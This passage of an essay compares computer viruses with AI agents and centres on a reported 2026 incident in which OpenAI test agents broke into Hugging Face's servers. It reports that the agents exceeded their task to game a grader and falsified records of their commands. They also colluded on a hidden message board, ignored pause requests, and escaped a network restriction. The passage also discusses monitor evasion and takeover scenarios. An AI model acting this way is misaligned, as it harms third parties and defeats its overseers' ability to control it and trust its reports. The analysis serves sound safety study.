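OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of these ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public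 could use in a more restricted form.

Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face concluded the agents wanted to cheat. OpenAI at first thought they were after the answers. The outside investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked, so that they could trick it. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct flags, but some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that a grader would also check how they had obtained the flags. Investigators know this because the agents write out their reasoning as they work. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have handed in their flags and received full marks without the break-in.

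On 10 July an agent found some Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the Internet and shared them. The next day agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and copied credentials and some private data. They also used accounts on four other services (OpenAI, 2026).

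Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets, so the harm was tiny compared with NotPetya's. Agents with that much access could have done far more damage, but destruction would not have helped them with their test. That was why they did no more, and the defences deserve no more credit for it than for Slammer's failure to erase hard disks.

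### Who noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving notes for one another |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the Internet, and an OpenAI team notices |
| 27 June | An alarm leads OpenAI staff to the agents, but they let the test continue |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI investigates an outage, closes some flaws and wipes the message board as a side effect |
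| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts the tests, and agents build a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents start running commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives |

Hugging Face noticed first, with the help of an AI system that sorts security alarms. Its staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. They had first tried well-known commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff instead used GLM-5.2, an openly available model that Hugging Face could run on its own machines. This is good evidence for Kurzweil's view that defenders need free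 access to tools. It also shows how safeguards can put lawful defenders at a disadvantage, since the attackers' safeguards had been turned off.

Hugging Face took about two days to shut the agents out, whereas Equifax had taken more than two months to notice its intruders. But the agents had spread in much less than two days.

As with WannaCry, the defenders at Hugging Face did the right things, but the attack ended so soon partly because of luck. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. By early that morning, all eleven agents that the investigators' analysis ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack had stopped. Nobody has explained why, though the investigators suspect that an outside process ended their runs. Activity had already fallen a great deal by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

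OpenAI did much worse, taking about eight weeks from the first sighting of the message board to understand what its agents had done. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that staff missed or failed to act on. On 17 July, OpenAI even contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected its data.

OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning and warns staff about dangerous plans, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, this was partly the old problem with patches, where a defence exists but nobody has installed it where it is needed.

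The outside investigation was valuable but limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at the days around the attack, which left out the missed warnings in May. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' account, although they said that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

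A less obvious weakness is that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. They needed AI because there were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Bengio had worried in 2019 about whether people could trust a defensive AI, and the investigators had specific reasons to distrust the one they used.

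### A virus and an AI agent compared

| | Virus or worm | AI agent that can replicate |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 404 bytes for Slammer | hundreds of gigabytes for a large open model |
| What it runs on | any vulnerable computer of the right type | several specialised processors, or a model running elsewhere |
| Adaptation | only as its author planned | can try a new method during an attack |
| Planning | follows fixed instructions | can set its own intermediate goals |
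| Deception | disguises its code or activity | can also falsify records and mislead people |
| Coordination | may pass on updates or orders | can share discoveries and divide up work |

Of these comparisons, only size clearly favours defenders. DeepSeek-R1, a large open model released in 2025, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a copy takes up 671 gigabytes, about 1.7 billion times the size of Slammer, and would take about 15 hours to download over a home connection of 100 megabits a second. Running it would take expensive processors and a lot of electricity, and somebody would probably notice the bill. It could not hide in millions of ordinary PCs as Conficker did.

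This advantage is smaller in a data centre, where a 10-gigabit-per-second link could transfer the same model in nine minutes and the right processors are already installed. It is also shrinking as engineers make small models more capable.

An agent can avoid the problem by leaving its model where it is and sending only small programs to the victim's machines. The OpenAI agents worked this way. Their models ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop all the agents by shutting those models down. Nobody could stop Conficker that way, or an AI that had installed its own weights on machines without the owners' knowledge.

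In the July incident, OpenAI wiped the message board and closed the flaws it knew about, but agents found other ways to communicate and reach the Internet within about two days of the restart. The agents changed their methods themselves, whereas Conficker's copies could not change until their author wrote a new version, which took weeks.

The agents planned on a larger scale than any one task required. One agent took over the notes of another that had less computing time left, then assigned work to hundreds of others. The investigators estimated that the agent that took over sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and closer to a fifth on its first day. Some agents recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' chances of passing the test but give the group useful information. The investigators thought the group achieved things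 that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

At least 20 percent of the agents showed interest in altering the records of their own actions. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. In every case they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic grader, not people, although people would have read the same records.

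The agents got in one another's way, ignored requests to pause and sometimes misunderstood what others were doing. A few refused to join because they judged the attack unethical, and at least one tried to stop the transfer of private data. But more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours joined in. One of them first hesitated because the work was unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent posted permission it had no right to give.

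Barak had argued that having many copies would help defenders, because some would probably misbehave early and get caught. He was partly right, since the agents' activity caused an outage a week before the break-in. But copies of the same model did not make independent decisions once they could talk to each other. A few agents refused to continue, but this did little to protect Hugging Face because hundreds of others were willing to.

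### Similar cases at Anthropic and the UK institute

Anthropic had similar trouble to OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. The tests went back to April, so the earliest case had gone undisclosed for about three months or more. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

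The UK's AI Security Institute also reported that agents had taken unsanctioned actions during its cyber tests. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack cite that incident as another case of agents improvising a message board, this time with agents from a different company. In September the institute published results from a simulated network. An early version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, attacked software suppliers outside its assigned task in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 6.3 percent. Everything in the network was fake, so nobody was harmed.

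All of these incidents happened during tests, mostly with safeguards reduced, so they are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave for ordinary customers. OpenAI later found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. However, the newer model was more likely than the older one to exceed its task in the institute's simulation, which suggests that developers may not be learning quickly enough from their mistakes.

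### Patches, pauses and a shelved release

Much of the response used methods familiar from the worms of the early 2000s. Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. OpenAI reported flaws to the maker of the software its agents had abused, and separated its research machines more strictly from the Internet. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attack called for old remedies, such as isolating untrusted code and limiting what each account can do. On that view, only the attacker's speed and independence were new.

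OpenAI also began to require monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during tests or reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. When one of the most serious alarms goes off, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is sensible, because on 27 June staff had traced an alarm to the agents and left the test running. Thirty minutes would have been ample against agents that took hours to spread, but it would be too slow against something like the Slammer worm, which infected nearly every computer it could in ten minutes.

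So far this fits Kurzweil's account well, because a repairable failure led to better defences within weeks. OpenAI's other measures fit it less well. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

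These changes did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and announced a pause in all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

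Kurzweil's fourth claim was that nobody needed to give up the technology. People did not stop developing operating systems because of viruses, although Microsoft briefly diverted its Windows programmers to look for flaws. In 2026 customers kept using the AI models they had, but OpenAI decided several times that it could not safely continue building or releasing the next ones. It intended to resume, so this was not relinquishment as Joy meant it. The pauses were closer to the temporary, well-defined moratoriums that Kurzweil had accepted by 2006, except that OpenAI adopted them only after its agents had caused harm.

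There was a practical reason to pause, because fixing the shared package service would close a security hole but not remove the model's tendency to look for holes. OpenAI found that this tendency had grown during training. Over one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and communicated without permission, and training had sometimes rewarded them for it. The tendency might therefore reappear wherever the model ran.

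Finding the cause of such behaviour is also much harder than taking a virus apart. Programmers understood the Morris worm in about a day by studying its code. After the July attack, METR, the research organisation where two of the three investigators worked, called for independent inquiries into the causes of such incidents, including whether particular training had produced the behaviour and whether the planned remedy would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months. By then, a company that has not paused may be training its next model with the same fault.

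Companies have taken a step towards such inquiries. In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised the same. Antivirus researchers never needed such an invitation, because anyone with an infected disk could study a virus. When only the developer has the model and the records, outsiders need its permission to check its account.

OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, agreed, but doubted there would be another as clear. In her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she wrote that the attack felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expected that within six months the best agents would probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company, and that they might then bring newer models into it and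 gradually gain control of the company's work.

"More than halfway" is an impression, and there is no agreed scale to check it against. Her forecast runs to the end of February 2027, so it is too early to judge. Her argument about the agents' deception is more persuasive. They worked hard to deceive a grader that did not exist, but did little to hide from people. If a later group of agents put the same effort into deceiving its human overseers, people might see fewer warnings as the danger grew, and learning from small failures would stop working.

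### Viruses as a warning

Some people draw the opposite lesson from the history of computer viruses. They respond to the claim that we could simply unplug a dangerous AI by saying that nobody has managed to unplug malicious software. Disconnecting one machine does nothing about the copies on others. Conficker was still on millions of machines after its opponents had blocked most of its domain names. People can also store and share the weights of an open AI model like any other file.

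Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry make an evolutionary version of this argument. They argue that any imperfect attempt to control an evolving AI will favour the copies best able to escape control, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes their paper and discusses the argument in his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

The effect can be quick. Suppose 10 of 1,000 copies of a program have a change that hides them from a scanner, and the scanner deletes 90 percent of the others each time it runs. The hidden copies' share of the total rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent after one run, 50 percent after two, and 91 percent after three. Only about 11 copies are then left, so the scanner looks successful, but it will hardly work on the survivors if they multiply.

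For self-copying programs to evolve, copies must differ in ways that affect their survival and must pass those differences on. Most computer viruses copied themselves exactly or varied in ways their authors had planned, so the important improvements came from people writing new versions. An AI agent that could rewrite its own instructions or retrain itself might improve without a person doing this. The argument that such programs could evolve is therefore stronger for AI than for viruses, though no AI has yet been found evolving freely on the Internet.

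The history of computer viruses is less discouraging than the warning suggests. Viruses as a class have never disappeared, but most individual ones have. Most of those that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani examined vanished within two months, and most of those in IBM's collection had never caused an incident on the computers IBM monitored. Even some successful kinds nearly died out, as program viruses did when people moved to Windows.

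Optimists also have to accept that the viruses that did survive often lasted for months after a remedy was on sale. If a surviving AI could plan and learn, it could use those months in ways that viruses such as Stoned and Form could not.

Boudry finds the comparison reassuring. He thinks AI systems will probably escape human control at some point, by accident or because somebody releases them, and would be very hard to remove completely. But he expects a long contest, as with viruses, in which neither side wins for good and well-behaved AI helps to hunt down the rest. In nature, too, parasites and predators rarely wipe out their hosts and prey. He makes an exception for an AI that improves itself too fast for anyone to respond, which he considers very implausible.

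Boudry also mentions a counterexample in a footnote. Early humans drove several large animal species to extinction because they were much more intelligent than their prey. He answers that wild AI would have to compete with tame AI as well as with people. This is LeCun's argument, and it has the same weakness. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be tame, and most of them joined the attack when others asked.

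Whether a wild AI would die out depends, as in Kephart and White's model, on how fast copies appear compared with how fast people remove them. Suppose an agent has about a one-in-eight chance of completing all four steps of replication, as in the earlier illustration. If each copy tries once a day and people find it after five days on average, it leaves an average of about 0.65 successors. The outbreak then shrinks and eventually ends, even though people don't catch every copy quickly.

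If each step worked 90 percent of the time instead of 60, the chance of completing all four would be about 66 percent. Each copy would leave more than three successors in the same five days, so the outbreak would grow. To stop it, people would have to find copies within about a day and a half on average. In July 2026, Hugging Face needed two days to lock out agents that were not trying hard to hide from it.
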